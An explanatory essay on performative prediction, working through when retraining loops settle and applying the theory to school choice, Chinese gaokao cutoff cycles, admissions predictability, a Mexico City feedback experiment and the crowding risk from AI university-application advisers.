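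Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other when sensitivity is low and curvature is high. An analyst who retrains under weak feedback therefore reaches nearly the lowest achievable prediction error.

In a test of retraining on a simulated lender with 18,357 credit records, borrowers adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers adjusted little, but did not settle when they adjusted a lot. The theorem guaranteed convergence only at the setting with the least adjustment, so a loop that doesn't meet its condition may still settle.

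### When the condition fails

If any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For instance, if the error has no curvature, even very weak feedback can prevent it from settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the error is a straight line in the model's one parameter, so the best value is always at one end of the permitted range. Each refit moves the parameter to the opposite end.

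Repeated retraining may never settle if the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, because there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Suppose 70 per cent of a group graduate with help and 40 per cent without it, and the school helps the group if its forecast is below 50 per cent. If the model forecasts 40 per cent, the school helps and 70 per cent graduate. The refitted model then forecasts 70 per cent, so the school stops helping and 40 per cent graduate. No forecast matches the result it causes, because any forecast below 50 per cent leads to 70 per cent graduating and any other leads to 40 per cent.

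Even without jumps, finding a stable model can be very hard. According to Farina and Perdomo, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when feedback is too strong for the convergence theorem to apply, the search belongs to a class of problems thought to have no efficient general solution.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by accepting a weaker kind of stability. They consider learning methods whose average error, over many rounds, comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. However people react, picking one of such a method's successive models at random gives a mixture that is stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have had a meaningfully lower error on the data that the whole sequence of models produced.

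One such method is to refit on all past rounds instead of only the latest. In the graduation example, a model that averages all past results would forecast 40, 55, 50, 47.5, 52 and 50 in successive years, then stay ever closer to 50. The group would get help in about one year out of three, and half its members would graduate on average. The forecast would match the long-run average but miss by 10 or 20 points in almost every year. Whether students who needed help got it would depend on which side of 50 the average fell that year.

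### Following one forecast from round to round

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a version of the loop simple enough to work through by hand. The expected outcome is

outcome = s + b × forecast

Here s is the stable component, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast. The feedback strength, b, is how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. It is positive if forecasts fulfil themselves and negative if they defeat themselves. A model fitted to the latest round by squared error, and flexible enough to fit it well, predicts the outcome just seen. So

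next forecast = s + b × current forecast

Suppose a website forecasts how many students will apply to a programme, and 30 would apply if there were no forecast. The first forecast, based on data from a year before the website existed, is 30. If students take a high forecast as a sign of quality, b is positive, but if it puts them off because they expect a crowd, b is negative.

| Feedback strength (b) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
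|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 58.1 | Settles at 60 |
| −0.5 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 20.6 | Alternates around 20 and settles there |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | Rises by 30 every round |
| 1.2 | 30 | 66 | 109.2 | 161.0 | 223.2 | Rises by more each round |

At a stable point, the forecast equals the outcome it causes, so both equal s / (1 − b). This gives 60 for b = 0.5 and 20 for b = −0.5. Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable point by b, so retraining settles if b lies between −1 and 1. At b = 1 there is no stable point, and the forecast falls 30 short of the outcome every year, however often analysts retrain. At b = 1.2 the formula gives −150, an impossible number of applications, and retraining moves the forecast away from it.

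Both s and b affect where the loop settles, but only b affects how fast. At b = 0.5, four rounds remove more than 90 per cent of the initial error, while at b = 0.9 it takes 22 rounds. That is about three weeks for an online shop that retrains every night, but 22 years for a school market that retrains once a year, and by then the schools would have changed. Hardt allows for such changes. If s and b vary from round to round but the feedback stays weak enough, the effect of the starting point still fades, but the loop may never settle because the point it approaches keeps moving.

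Real markets also have a limited number of participants. If only 200 students could apply to the programme, the forecasts at b = 1.2 would climb to 200 within a few rounds and stop there, because everyone would already be applying. The loop would have settled and the forecast would be exactly right, even though 170 of the 200 applicants would have applied because of the forecast.

### Using a penalty to make the loop settle

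An analyst can force a runaway loop to settle by penalising large forecasts. In ordinary machine learning, a penalty of this kind helps a model to work on new cases. Hardt uses it to weaken the feedback. The analyst minimises the squared error plus λ times the square of the forecast, where λ is the size of the penalty. The best forecast is then the expected outcome divided by 1 + λ:

next forecast = (s + b × current forecast) / (1 + λ)

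With s = 30, b = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the next forecast is 20 + 0.8 × the current forecast. The forecast now settles at 100, and its distance from that value shrinks by a fifth each round. For any positive feedback b, a penalty λ larger than b − 1 makes the forecast settle.

But when the website forecasts 100 applications, 30 + 1.2 × 100 = 150 students apply, so the forecast is 50 too low this year and every year after. Checking only whether the model has stopped changing would miss this error. The penalty also causes errors in loops that would have settled without it. At b = 0.5, the unpenalised model settles at a correct forecast of 60. With the same penalty, it settles at 30, while 45 students apply.

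Hardt claims that retraining preserves the ranking of the options by their stable components, though he does not expect the forecasts themselves to be accurate. Suppose two programmes have stable components of 30 and 20, and b = 1.2 for both. With the penalty, their forecasts settle at 100 and about 67, in the correct order and ratio. For a site that only needs to rank its options, he proves a similar result without a penalty. After each round, the analyst rescales all the forecasts together to keep their overall size fixed. Their proportions then approach those of the stable components, however strong the positive feedback is.

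This reassurance depends on feedback being equally strong for every option, which is doubtful in a school market. Families may know the large local schools well and rely on the website for the others. Suppose one programme has s = 30 and b = 0.2, and a less familiar one has s = 20 and b = 0.6. Without a penalty, their forecasts settle at 37.5 and 50. Both forecasts are accurate, but the programme that fewer students would have chosen on their own now ranks first. Hardt's formulas cover this case, since b can differ between options, but his conclusion about rankings does not hold here.

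Accuracy has a further limit as a measure of a model when feedback is strong. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the students told they have a 70 per cent chance of passing do pass. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible prediction error. In a course where forecasts are completely self-fulfilling (s = 0 and b = 1), a forecast of 50 per cent comes true but has the largest error for individual students, because nobody can tell which half will pass. Forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent also come true, with no error. If a model forecast 0 per cent for everyone, every student would fail, and the model would be stable, calibrated and perfectly accurate.

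### When people react slowly

These models assume that people react at once, and only to the latest forecast. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let each round's data also depend on the previous round's data. For example, a programme that was popular last year may still have a good reputation this year, whatever the website forecasts.

In one of their examples, last year's outcome pulls on this year's as strongly as the forecast does:

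outcome = s + b × forecast + b × last outcome

After retraining, the forecast equals last year's outcome, so the two pulls add up to 2b. Retraining now settles only if b is below 0.5, where before it needed to be below 1. With s = 30 and b = 0.6, a market without memory would settle at 75, but a market with this kind of memory behaves like the runaway case of b = 1.2. Brown and colleagues' general theorem tightens the condition in the same way. It requires

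sensitivity < curvature / (curvature + smoothness)

where sensitivity now covers people's reaction to past data as well as to the model.

Slow reactions can also make a loop more stable. Brown and colleagues describe a population in which a fixed share adapts to the new model in each round while the rest do not change. If b = −1.5 and everyone adapted immediately, the forecasts would swing more widely every year. If only half the population adapts each year, each swing is a quarter the size of the last, and the loop soon settles. At b = 0.5 it still settles at 60 but takes longer, and at b = 1.2 it still diverges. Partial adaptation therefore dampens overreaction to a self-defeating forecast, but it cannot stabilize a self-fulfilling one whose b exceeds 1. It helps where reputation did harm because it replaces part of the reaction to the forecast with past behavior, while reputation adds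 to that reaction.

Some families may hear about a new forecast later than others, for example because their school has no careers adviser. Brown and colleagues model this with groups that respond to the current model, the previous one, the one before that, and so on. Retraining still converges under the original condition of Perdomo and colleagues, so the feedback need not be weaker than it would be without the delay. An analyst could instead wait for every group to catch up before retraining. In a version of the credit simulation with three groups, waiting meant retraining fewer times but took more rounds to settle. It improved fairness only slightly. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest with ordinary retraining, and 2.09 per cent more with waiting.

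Brown and colleagues judge a model by its error after the population has fully adapted to it. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the best model by this standard is the single model that, if kept in use, has the lowest long-term error. This standard suits a bank that lends to the same borrowers for decades. In school choice, the students are new every year, so those who apply while the loop is still settling are affected by its errors and never benefit from the later accuracy.

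### Several predictors in one market

A student may consult a government site, a newspaper ranking and a private app, each with its own model. Each model then learns from data that the others have influenced. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study this situation in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, with competing colleges and map services among their examples. They show that if the errors are smooth and curved enough and the data do not react too strongly to the models, retraining leaves exactly one combination of models unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it.

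Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, state the condition using the same factor as the single-model theorem, sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. Sensitivity here measures how strongly a predictor's data react to changes in all the models together. The squares of the predictors' factors must add up to less than 1, so with four identical predictors, each factor must be below 0.5.

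In this recursion, adding predictors can stop the forecasts from settling. Suppose three websites forecast applications to the same programme, each with a feedback strength of 0.4. With any one of them alone, the forecasts would settle at 50. If students respond fully to all three, the combined strength is 1.2 and the forecasts grow without limit, even though each website's own influence is modest. If students instead divide the same attention among the three sites, each has a third of the original 0.4, and the market still settles at 50. Whether competition destabilises the loop therefore depends on how far new websites add to students' total response rather than divide it.

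Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study self-defeating forecasts, where every predictor's forecasts push the outcome down. Each predictor adjusts its model a little in every round, rather than refitting it from scratch, in the direction that would have reduced its latest error. If the adjustments are small enough, the models converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed adjustment size, the system can become chaotic when the predictors' combined influence exceeds a certain level. Two sequences of forecasts that start almost identically can then drift apart and come close together again without end.

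A single predictor can produce chaos if its influence is large enough. In the simulations, one model divided its weight between two features, and the stable weight on the first was 0.7. With small adjustments, the weight converged to 0.7. With larger adjustments and a combined influence of 14, it changed unpredictably for all 100 rounds, with or without added noise in the data. At that influence, a one-unit change in the forecast moves the outcome 14 units in the opposite direction, a far stronger effect than the school-choice experiments suggest. The weights also had to stay between 0 and 1, which prevents the forecasts from growing forever, as they would in the simple recursion, but does not make them settle.

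Cautious updating helps when forecasts are self-defeating. In the simple recursion, moving the model only part of the way towards its refitted value has the same effect as partial adaptation by the population. Small steps damp the swings at b = −1.5 but only slow the runaway growth at b = 1.2.

### Where matching markets strain the theory

The convergence theorem requires that a small change in the model produce a small change in the data, but rank-order lists can change abruptly. If a student values two schools equally, the slightest difference in their forecasts decides which one she lists first. A small change in estimated risk could also switch the Chilean school warning on or off, because the warning appeared only above a fixed level of risk.

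Even when individual choices jump, the average across a large population can change smoothly. Suppose 1,000 students are choosing between two schools, with preferences spread evenly from a 20-point lead for one school to a 20-point lead for the other. If the students weight their own view and the forecast equally, a one-point change in the forecast for one school changes the first choice of about 25 of them. If they give the forecast nine times the weight of their own view, the same change moves about 225. If most students know neither school and follow the forecast entirely, almost all of them may switch at once. The theory's smoothness condition therefore depends on students having varied opinions of their own, which is least likely for the schools they know least about and most need a forecast for.

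Limited places create another difficulty, because one student's match depends on everyone else's list. The distribution map can accommodate this in principle, since it describes the data for the whole population at once, but analysts then cannot judge the feedback one school at a time. Suppose each extra applicant in a school's forecast attracts 0.6 applicants to that school and takes 0.5 from its only rival. Studied separately, each school has b = 0.6, so its forecasts would appear to settle. But if the schools are equally attractive in themselves, the gap between their forecasts grows by 10 per cent every round, because one school's gain is largely the other's loss. A gap of 2 applicants becomes about 5 after ten rounds. The total for the two schools settles almost at once, so a district that tracked only total applications would miss the growing gap.

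Hardt's general theorem covers such cross-effects. It requires every combination of forecasts to die down over time, including the difference between two schools' forecasts. It also assumes that the effects are linear, but limited places make the effects of applications nonlinear, including their effect on admission cutoffs. An extra application to a half-empty school displaces nobody, but at a full school it can move a chain of students, as Ana's change of mind did in the three-student example.

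The theory also assumes that the data keep covering every case the model has to predict. Hardt allows forecasts to change how often each kind of case appears, but not to eliminate any kind. In a matching market, some combinations of student and school do disappear. For example, once all the students like Ana followed the forecast to West, the model could not learn how well they would have done at South. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. The comparison fits unusually well here, because no new data can challenge the model's forecast of how these students would do at South.

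Missing combinations also undermine the guarantee of a single stable point. If a model has a separate parameter for students like Ana at South, and no such student goes there, changing that parameter does not change the error. The curvature that the theorem relies on is then zero in that direction, and any forecast for South below the 60 forecast for West can last indefinitely. Which forecast lasts depends on where the model started. An analyst could restore the curvature with a penalty like Hardt's, and the loop would again have a single stable point. But the penalty would pull the forecast for South towards zero, and students would have even less reason to go there and provide the data that could correct it.

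## What happens when many applicants follow the same forecast to limited places?

A forecast that is accurate for one student can become wrong when many students act on it. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and a website gives each of 400 students with similar scores an 80 per cent chance of getting in. Each forecast may be accurate if that student applies while the others go elsewhere. If all 400 apply, at most 100 can succeed, so their average chance is no better than 25 per cent.

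When a programme is forecast to be easy to get into, more people apply, which makes it harder to get into. A forecast that it will be hard has the opposite effect, so the feedback strength b in Hardt's recursion is usually negative.

### Big years and small years

Like the students in Ye's experiment, applicants to Chinese universities know their scores on the gaokao, the national entrance exam, but have to guess this year's cutoffs from those of previous years.

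Zhang and Wang (2018), in *Effective Predictions of Gaokao Admission Scores for College Applications in Mainland China*, describe a pattern known as "big year, small year". In a big year, many students happen to apply for the same subject at the same university, and the cutoff rises well above its usual level. The high cutoff discourages the next year's applicants, so the cutoff then falls well below its usual level, which can attract many applicants again. Zhang and Wang treat the pattern as common knowledge and give no data on how many programmes it affects or how large the swings are.

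An invented programme with five places shows how the swings could become large. Last year's cutoff was 640, so this year most students scoring below 650 apply elsewhere. Three students apply with 670, 660 and 655, and two others take a chance with 590 and 575. All five get in, so the cutoff falls to 575. The year after, hundreds of students scoring above 600 think they are safe and apply. The best five have scores between 650 and 675, so the cutoff jumps to 650. The programme has not changed, and just as many students would have liked to attend it in both years.

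Students lose out in both years. In the small year, a student with 630 who wants the programme does not apply, and someone with 575 takes the place she could have had. She and the programme would both prefer each other to what they got. The assignment is stable under the lists students submitted, but not under their true preferences. In the big year, students with 640 count on a place in the programme and do not get one.

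A high cutoff can also attract applicants who take it as a sign of prestige, which pushes b upwards. According to Zhang and Wang, Wang and Wu found that the gap between the cutoffs of top-ranking universities and the minimum score for their tier grew over ten years, by an average of 45.9 points in the science exam and 24.3 in the liberal-arts exam. Self-fulfilling prestige could explain this increase, but so could a growing demand for famous universities that was unrelated to past cutoffs. For any one programme, b combines the deterrent effect of a high cutoff with its attraction.

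### The cycle in numbers

A simple calculation shows when such swings die out. Suppose everyone uses the same forecast of a programme's cutoff, and

cutoff = s + b × forecast

The numbers below are hypothetical. The exam is marked out of 750, and the cutoff in the first year is 620. In the second year, everyone uses the first year's cutoff as the forecast. From the third year on, they use either the previous year's cutoff or the mean of the previous two.

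| Feedback | Forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.5, s = 900 | Last year's cutoff | 620 | 590 | 605 | 598 | 601 | 599 | 600 |
| b = −1.5, s = 1500 | Last year's cutoff | 620 | 570 | 645 | 533 | 701 | 448 | 828 |
| b = −1.5, s = 1500 | Mean of last two cutoffs | 620 | 570 | 608 | 617 | 582 | 601 | 613 |

Both values of s exceed the maximum exam score, but this does not matter because s is the cutoff the straight line would give for a forecast of zero, which nobody would publish. The resting point, s / (1 − b), is 600 in all three rows.

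When the forecast is last year's cutoff, this is Hardt's recursion again, so the swings die out at b = −0.5 and grow at b = −1.5. With b = −1.5, the formula gives an impossible cutoff of 828 by the seventh year. A real programme would hit some limit before then, such as running out of applicants, but its cutoff could keep swinging between extremes.

Using the mean of the last two cutoffs calms the same programme down. To see why, measure every cutoff by its distance from 600. Under the two-year mean,

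this year's distance = (b / 2) × (last year's distance + the distance the year before)

Now look for a pattern in which the distance is multiplied by the same number, r, every year. Such a pattern has to satisfy

r² = (b / 2) × (r + 1)

This quadratic equation has two solutions, whose product is −b / 2. For b between −8 and 0, they are a pair of complex numbers of equal size, so the cutoff moves in a wave. The wave's height is multiplied each year by √(−b / 2), which is below 1 when b is above −2, so the wave then dies out. If the forecast is last year's cutoff, b has to be above −1 for the swings to die out.

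At b = −1.5 the factor is √0.75, or about 0.87, so the swings shrink by about 13 per cent a year. At b = −2 they never shrink. Distances of 20 and −30 are followed by 10, and the same three values then repeat every three years. By similar algebra, a three-year mean keeps the cutoff stable for b above −3.

Averaging slows the return to normal when the feedback is weak. At b = −0.2, a forecast based on last year alone removes 80 per cent of the distance each year, while the two-year mean removes about 68 per cent. A mean also takes longer to reflect a lasting change, such as a new building that makes a programme more popular. Averaging does not help when b is positive. The limit is still 1, because averaging two equally inflated cutoffs does not reduce the inflation.

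The wider range applies only if the whole market reacts to the average. If one family averages past cutoffs while everyone else looks at last year's, it will not calm the market and may not even get a good forecast. At b = −1.5, after a cutoff of 620, the best guess is that many applicants will stay away and the cutoff will fall to 570. But if everyone forecasts 570, they all apply, and the cutoff rises to 1500 − 1.5 × 570 = 645, so advice to pick programmes that had a high cutoff last year works only while few people follow it.

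### How well do past cutoffs predict new ones?

Zhang and Wang use data from the last two years to deal with the big-year, small-year pattern. For each year, they find the cutoff's rank among all of that year's candidates in the province, then look up which score has the same rank this year. This removes the effect of changes in the exam's difficulty. They adjust the two resulting predictions for changes in the provincial minimum score and take their mean.

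Zhang and Wang tested the method by predicting 2015 cutoffs from 2013 and 2014 records. For science students applying to first-tier universities in Henan province, the best version came within 7 points of the cutoff, on a 750-point scale, for 90.6 per cent of universities. The plain mean of the last two years' scores, which they say teachers commonly used, came that close for only 17.8 per cent.

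That gap is weak evidence about cycles. Most of it probably comes from using ranks, because even the simplest rank method reached 84.8 per cent. All the methods averaged two years, so the test cannot show whether averaging helped. The high accuracy suggests that cutoffs at most first-tier universities did not swing wildly, at least in rank. But a university's overall cutoff could hide swings in individual subjects, which have fewer places and where the pattern should be strongest.

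The 91 per cent accuracy also came from a backtest, and students in 2015 had not seen these forecasts. If most of them had, some would have changed their lists, and the cutoffs would have moved. The forecasts might therefore not be as accurate when most students use them.

List length may matter more than the forecasting method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Scores to Careers* that some Chinese provinces now let students list up to 112 choices, up from 6 to 10. The system takes students in order of their scores and gives each one the first programme on their list that still has room. With so many choices, a student can put a difficult programme at the top and still list plenty of safer ones, so last year's high cutoff is no reason to leave it out. Longer lists should therefore bring b closer to zero and weaken the cycle. They may not end the cycle, since nearly a third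 of surveyed applicants to Chile's selective universities left their favourite programme off their list even though they had room for it.

### When the other applicants change

Even without a cycle, limited places make individual admissions hard to predict from past records. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) distinguish two reasons for this in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*.

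Dong and colleagues define instability as the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one new person applies. If a school simply takes the 100 students with the highest grades, a strong newcomer displaces only the student in 100th place, so the instability is 1. It can be higher where a school wants particular combinations of students. In their example, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it fills the remaining places with bassists. When another cellist applies, the department takes her and a violinist it had rejected, and drops two bassists, so one application changes the results of three other people.

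Variability, the second measure, applies in its main form to rules with an instability of 1. It counts how many different admitted students could lose their place to a single newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is. A school that ranks everyone by grades has a variability of 1, because a newcomer can only displace the admitted student with the lowest grades. If a school fills half its places by English scores and the other half by mathematics scores, the variability is 2, because a newcomer who is good at English threatens one student and a newcomer who is good at mathematics threatens another.

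Dong and colleagues prove that no rule that fills a fixed number of places can have an instability of zero. The usual prediction model gives each applicant a score and predicts admission if the score passes a fixed threshold. Its prediction for an applicant doesn't depend on who else applies, so it cannot fully reproduce any rule with limited places. A model that ranks all the applicants and predicts admission for the top 100 can reproduce the decisions of a school that uses a single ranking, but not those of a rule with higher instability or variability, however much data it has.

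Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using records from New York City's high-school match, which covered 58,500 students in 2021 and 57,331 in 2022. They studied 199 programmes that had turned away at least one applicant in each year. Schools sometimes change their admission rules, which would make prediction harder for an unrelated reason, so they used a simulator to apply the same rules to both years' applicants. The simulator matched 98.8 per cent of the real decisions in 2022.

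They trained a separate model for each programme on the 2021 applicants and their simulated results. They then tested each model on a series of pools, replacing 10 per cent of the 2021 applicants with applicants from 2022, then 20 per cent, and so on until all the applicants were from 2022.

Accuracy fell as the pool moved away from the training data, more so for rules with higher instability or variability. It barely fell for programmes with a single ranking. The loss was larger for programmes that reserved places for disadvantaged students or filled separate quotas for low, middle and high achievers, although it was not much larger at a variability of 6 than at 3. Dong and colleagues also invented rules with no limit on places, and accuracy stayed roughly constant under those.

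Predictions got worse even for the 2021 applicants who remained in the mixed pools, because some of their competitors were different. The models had been trained on these same applicants, and nothing about the applicants themselves had changed.

Real advisers would have a harder task than the models in the main test, which could rank everyone in the new pool. A website that advises students before the deadline does not know who will apply. When Dong and colleagues used fixed thresholds instead of rankings, accuracy dropped for every type of programme. Grades had also risen by 2022, when more than half the students were in the top band, and a threshold learned in 2021 was badly wrong for programmes that selected by grades.

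New York introduced its own admission forecasts only in the 2024–25 application year, so they did not cause the change in applicants between 2021 and 2022, and the experiment does not measure feedback. It does show how sensitive a forecast is to changes in the applicant pool, which a popular forecast can itself cause. The experiment also treated each programme separately, so it leaves out the chains of displaced students that a real match can produce.

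New York City simulates the schools' known rules on an assumed pool of applicants, rather than training a model on past decisions, and shows families whether their chances are low, medium or high. This avoids part of the problem and handles quotas and reserved places correctly, but the city still has to guess who will apply, and its forecasts may affect who does.

### Feedback on a mock exam in Mexico City

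A small experiment cannot reveal crowding, because a few thousand students do not change the cutoffs in a large market. *Perceived Ability and School Choices* (Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana, 2026) combines an experiment in Mexico City with a model of what would happen if every applicant received the same information.

Close to 300,000 students apply to the city's public high schools each year. They rank up to 20 schools before taking the exam that determines who gets in. They receive a booklet with each school's cutoffs for the past three years, but they have to guess their own score, and most guess too high. Among sampled students who got no feedback, more than 80 per cent overestimated their score in a practice exam.

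In 2014 the researchers gave this practice exam in 90 middle schools in poor neighbourhoods. Students at 44 of the schools learned their scores before they submitted their lists, and saw how they compared with their class and with the previous year's applicants. The practice score predicted the real one well, with a correlation of 0.82. The feedback reduced the average overestimate from 14.7 points to 6.5 on a 128-point scale. Stronger students then became less likely than weaker ones to end up in technical and vocational schools.

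Three years later, weaker students who had received feedback were more likely to have finished high school on time. The estimated gain for a student one standard deviation below average in achievement was 5.4 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Among students without feedback, 45 per cent finished on time. The estimated gain for an average student was 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that weaker students gained more is weak once Bobba and colleagues correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

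To study the effect at full scale, they estimated how students with and without feedback valued different kinds of school. They applied these estimates to all 284,412 eligible applicants in 2014 and ran the city's assignment procedure twice, letting the cutoffs adjust. A second model, fitted to earlier applicants' records, predicted who would finish on time.

Universal feedback raised the share of students who got their first choice, the usual measure of a matching procedure's success, from 16 to 25 per cent. But many better-off students lost interest in the elite schools, which are attached to two prestigious universities. Cutoffs at most of these schools fell slightly, and poorer students with high scores took many of the places that opened up. Students at elite schools are also the least likely to finish on time. On average, attending one lowers the chance by about 18 percentage points.

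As a result, high-scoring students from the poorest neighbourhoods became 4 to 7 points less likely to finish on time, while the highest-scoring students from the richest areas became about 10 points more likely to do so. The students who lost out came from poor areas, like those in the experiment, but they had higher scores than the students who had gained most in it.

In another run of the model, only applicants from the poorest neighbourhoods, who made up less than a fifth of the total, received feedback. The lowest-scoring students in this group became 1.1 points more likely to finish on time. When everyone received feedback, the same students became 0.8 points less likely to finish on time. They also lost places at ordinary academic schools, where demand from better-off students had increased. These changes are small, but the two runs differed only in how many other people received the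 information.

The result's reliability depends on how well the model predicts the behavior of better-off students. The experiment took place almost entirely in poor areas, so Bobba and colleagues had to infer how richer students would react to feedback from differences among mostly poor ones. They show that the model reproduces the real cutoffs well, with a correlation of 0.88, but that check uses the estimates for students without feedback. No similar check exists for the version in which everyone gets feedback.

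Finishing on time is also a narrow measure of success. A student may reasonably prefer an elite school with a route to a famous university, even at the risk of taking an extra year. The model covers only one round, but the new cutoffs would appear in the next year's booklet, and the lower cutoffs for elite schools might attract back some of the students who had left.

### AI advisers in China

China now has a much larger source of shared advice. In June 2026, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance offered free AI tools for choosing a university, and the Ministry of Education relaunched its own free system with AI recommendations, according to *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026). *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reports that millions of families used chatbots for this purpose.

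More exact figures appear in Zhang's article, in Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), and in 南方+'s *让AI帮填高考志愿火了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the boom in AI application advice. Some of these figures come from the companies.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 92 million | Expected users of AI application tools in 2026 | iiMedia Research, a market research firm | Zhang |
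| 78.4 per cent | Candidates who have used AI to search for universities or draw up a plan | iiMedia Research | Zhang |
| About 250 million | Users of Baidu's gaokao services in 2026 | Baidu | 南方+ |
| 14 million | People who asked Alibaba's Qwen about the gaokao in 2026 | Alibaba | 南方+ |
| Nearly 80 million | Questions about applications that Tencent's Yuanbao had answered by the day after results came out | Tencent | 南方+ |
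| Over 10 million | Users of Baidu's application assistant on 25 June 2025 | Unnamed media reports | Xinhua |

The education ministry says 12.9 million people registered for the exam in 2026. The forecast of 92 million users is seven times that number, so it must include parents or count people more than once. Baidu's total is about 19 times the number of candidates and covers more than advice on applications. The 78.4 per cent figure is the most useful for judging feedback. If it is right, around 10 million candidates used AI in some way. But Zhang does not explain how iiMedia arrived at the figure, and candidates who used AI to search for a university did not necessarily follow its recommendations.

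Chen and colleagues describe one popular tool, Quark GaoKao. A student or parent enters an exam score, provincial rank and preferences such as location. The tool then lists universities as ambitious, suitable or safe choices, with an estimated chance of admission and past cutoffs for each. In the researchers' example, a student from Henan with a score of 600 sees 16 ambitious, 46 suitable and 447 safe choices.

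Students with the same score in the same province can easily get similar lists from AI tools. 南方+ warns that near-identical answers could lead applicants to crowd into the same programmes and miss out on places. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that Chinese education experts fear "a surge in similar applications". *高考志愿填报莫过度迷信AI* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, calls the danger "algorithmic resonance" and argues that cutoffs will rise for the subjects that AI tools favour, making previously safe choices risky.

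Crowding would be especially harmful if it affected several choices on the same list, because a long list would then give less protection than it seems to. Suppose a student lists three safe choices and has a 20 per cent chance of rejection from each. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three reject her is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if the same tool sends everyone with her score to those three choices, all three may become harder to get into in the same year. In the extreme case where they always accept or reject her together, the chance that all three reject her is 20 per cent.

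Crowding may be less severe than the warnings suggest, because different AI tools can give different advice. When reporters for Xinhua gave several AI tools the same request, the tools agreed on only two of the nine universities they recommended (李, 周 and 赵, 2025, *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？*). This was a single informal test, but such disagreement makes a single national crowd less likely. The millions of people who use the same tool could still get similar answers.

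The newer tools may also vary their advice more. Alibaba's product manager told 南方+ that Qwen takes account of personality, interests and preferred cities, so two students with identical scores will get different plans if their preferences differ, though this is the company's description of its own product. Chen Hao, an AI researcher at Xidian University, told the same outlet that personalised recommendations could avoid some of the earlier crowding. How much they avoid depends on how much students' stated preferences vary. If most students ask for a well-paid job in a large city, personalised advice could still point them to the same programmes.

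The effect of AI also depends on what it replaces. Families already shared a forecast when they all looked up last year's cutoffs in the same official guide. A tool that uses several years of ranks could be more stabilising than the guide, for the same reasons as the two-year mean. It could also spread applicants out. A ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou told He that his family used to know only the universities near home, and that AI had shown them which universities across the country his son's score could get him into. If many families widen their search this way, demand for local universities may fall while competition for places elsewhere grows. But people who used to ignore or misread the official guide may now act on its contents through a chatbot, which would make the total response stronger and push b further below zero.

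None of these sources measures whether AI tools have moved a cutoff. The newspaper warnings are predictions, and Chen and colleagues interviewed 32 students, parents and experts about how they used the tools, which cannot show an effect on the market. A rise in one programme's cutoff would not be enough evidence either, since the programme might have become more popular anyway or cut its places. A convincing study would compare programmes that the tools often recommended with similar ones that they rarely recommended, tracking their cutoffs, measured in ranks, for several years. It would need records of how many people received each recommendation, which probably only the companies have.

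## Does the loop change what people want, or only what they report?

If a chatbot leads thousands of applicants to list the same university first, that university's cutoff rises even if none of them has come to want it more, because crowding depends only on the lists. Whether the applicants are better off depends on what they want, which their lists may not show.

The warnings on Chile's school platform led families to lengthen their lists, with no sign that their tastes changed. Families see such warnings only while applying, but people looking for a partner or a job may see a site's recommendations every day for months. That much exposure could change their tastes, and analysts would then be training the model on tastes it had helped to create.

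### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Suppose a website recommends a school called West to a student, and she lists it first. She may have wanted West already, and the site may have recommended it because similar students had chosen it. The recommendation may have persuaded her, or she may never have looked at another school.

Researchers can rule out the first explanation by randomly choosing who sees the recommendation. That leaves the other two, and two small models show why researchers cannot distinguish them using match records. In both models, 100 students choose between North and West, and each has room for everyone. Without a recommendation, 60 choose North and 40 choose West. The site then recommends West to all of them.

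- **Attention:** half the students look only at the recommended school and go there. The other half compare both schools and choose as they would have anyway. West gets 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70 students.
- **Persuasion:** all the students compare both schools, but the recommendation wins over half of those who preferred North. West gets 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 students.

| | Attention | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
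| Students who go to West | 70 | 70 |
| Students who now want West most | 40 | 70 |
| Students at a school they do not want most | 30 | 0 |
| Students who would pick West if they chose again, with both schools in view and no recommendation | 40 | 70 |

The attention and persuasion models agree for other numbers too. Suppose a share w of students want the recommended school and the recommendation works on a share a. The share who go there is a + (1 − a)w under the attention model and w + a(1 − w) under the persuasion model, and both expressions equal a + w − aw. The two models therefore produce the same matches whichever school the site recommends, and more years of data would not help tell them apart.

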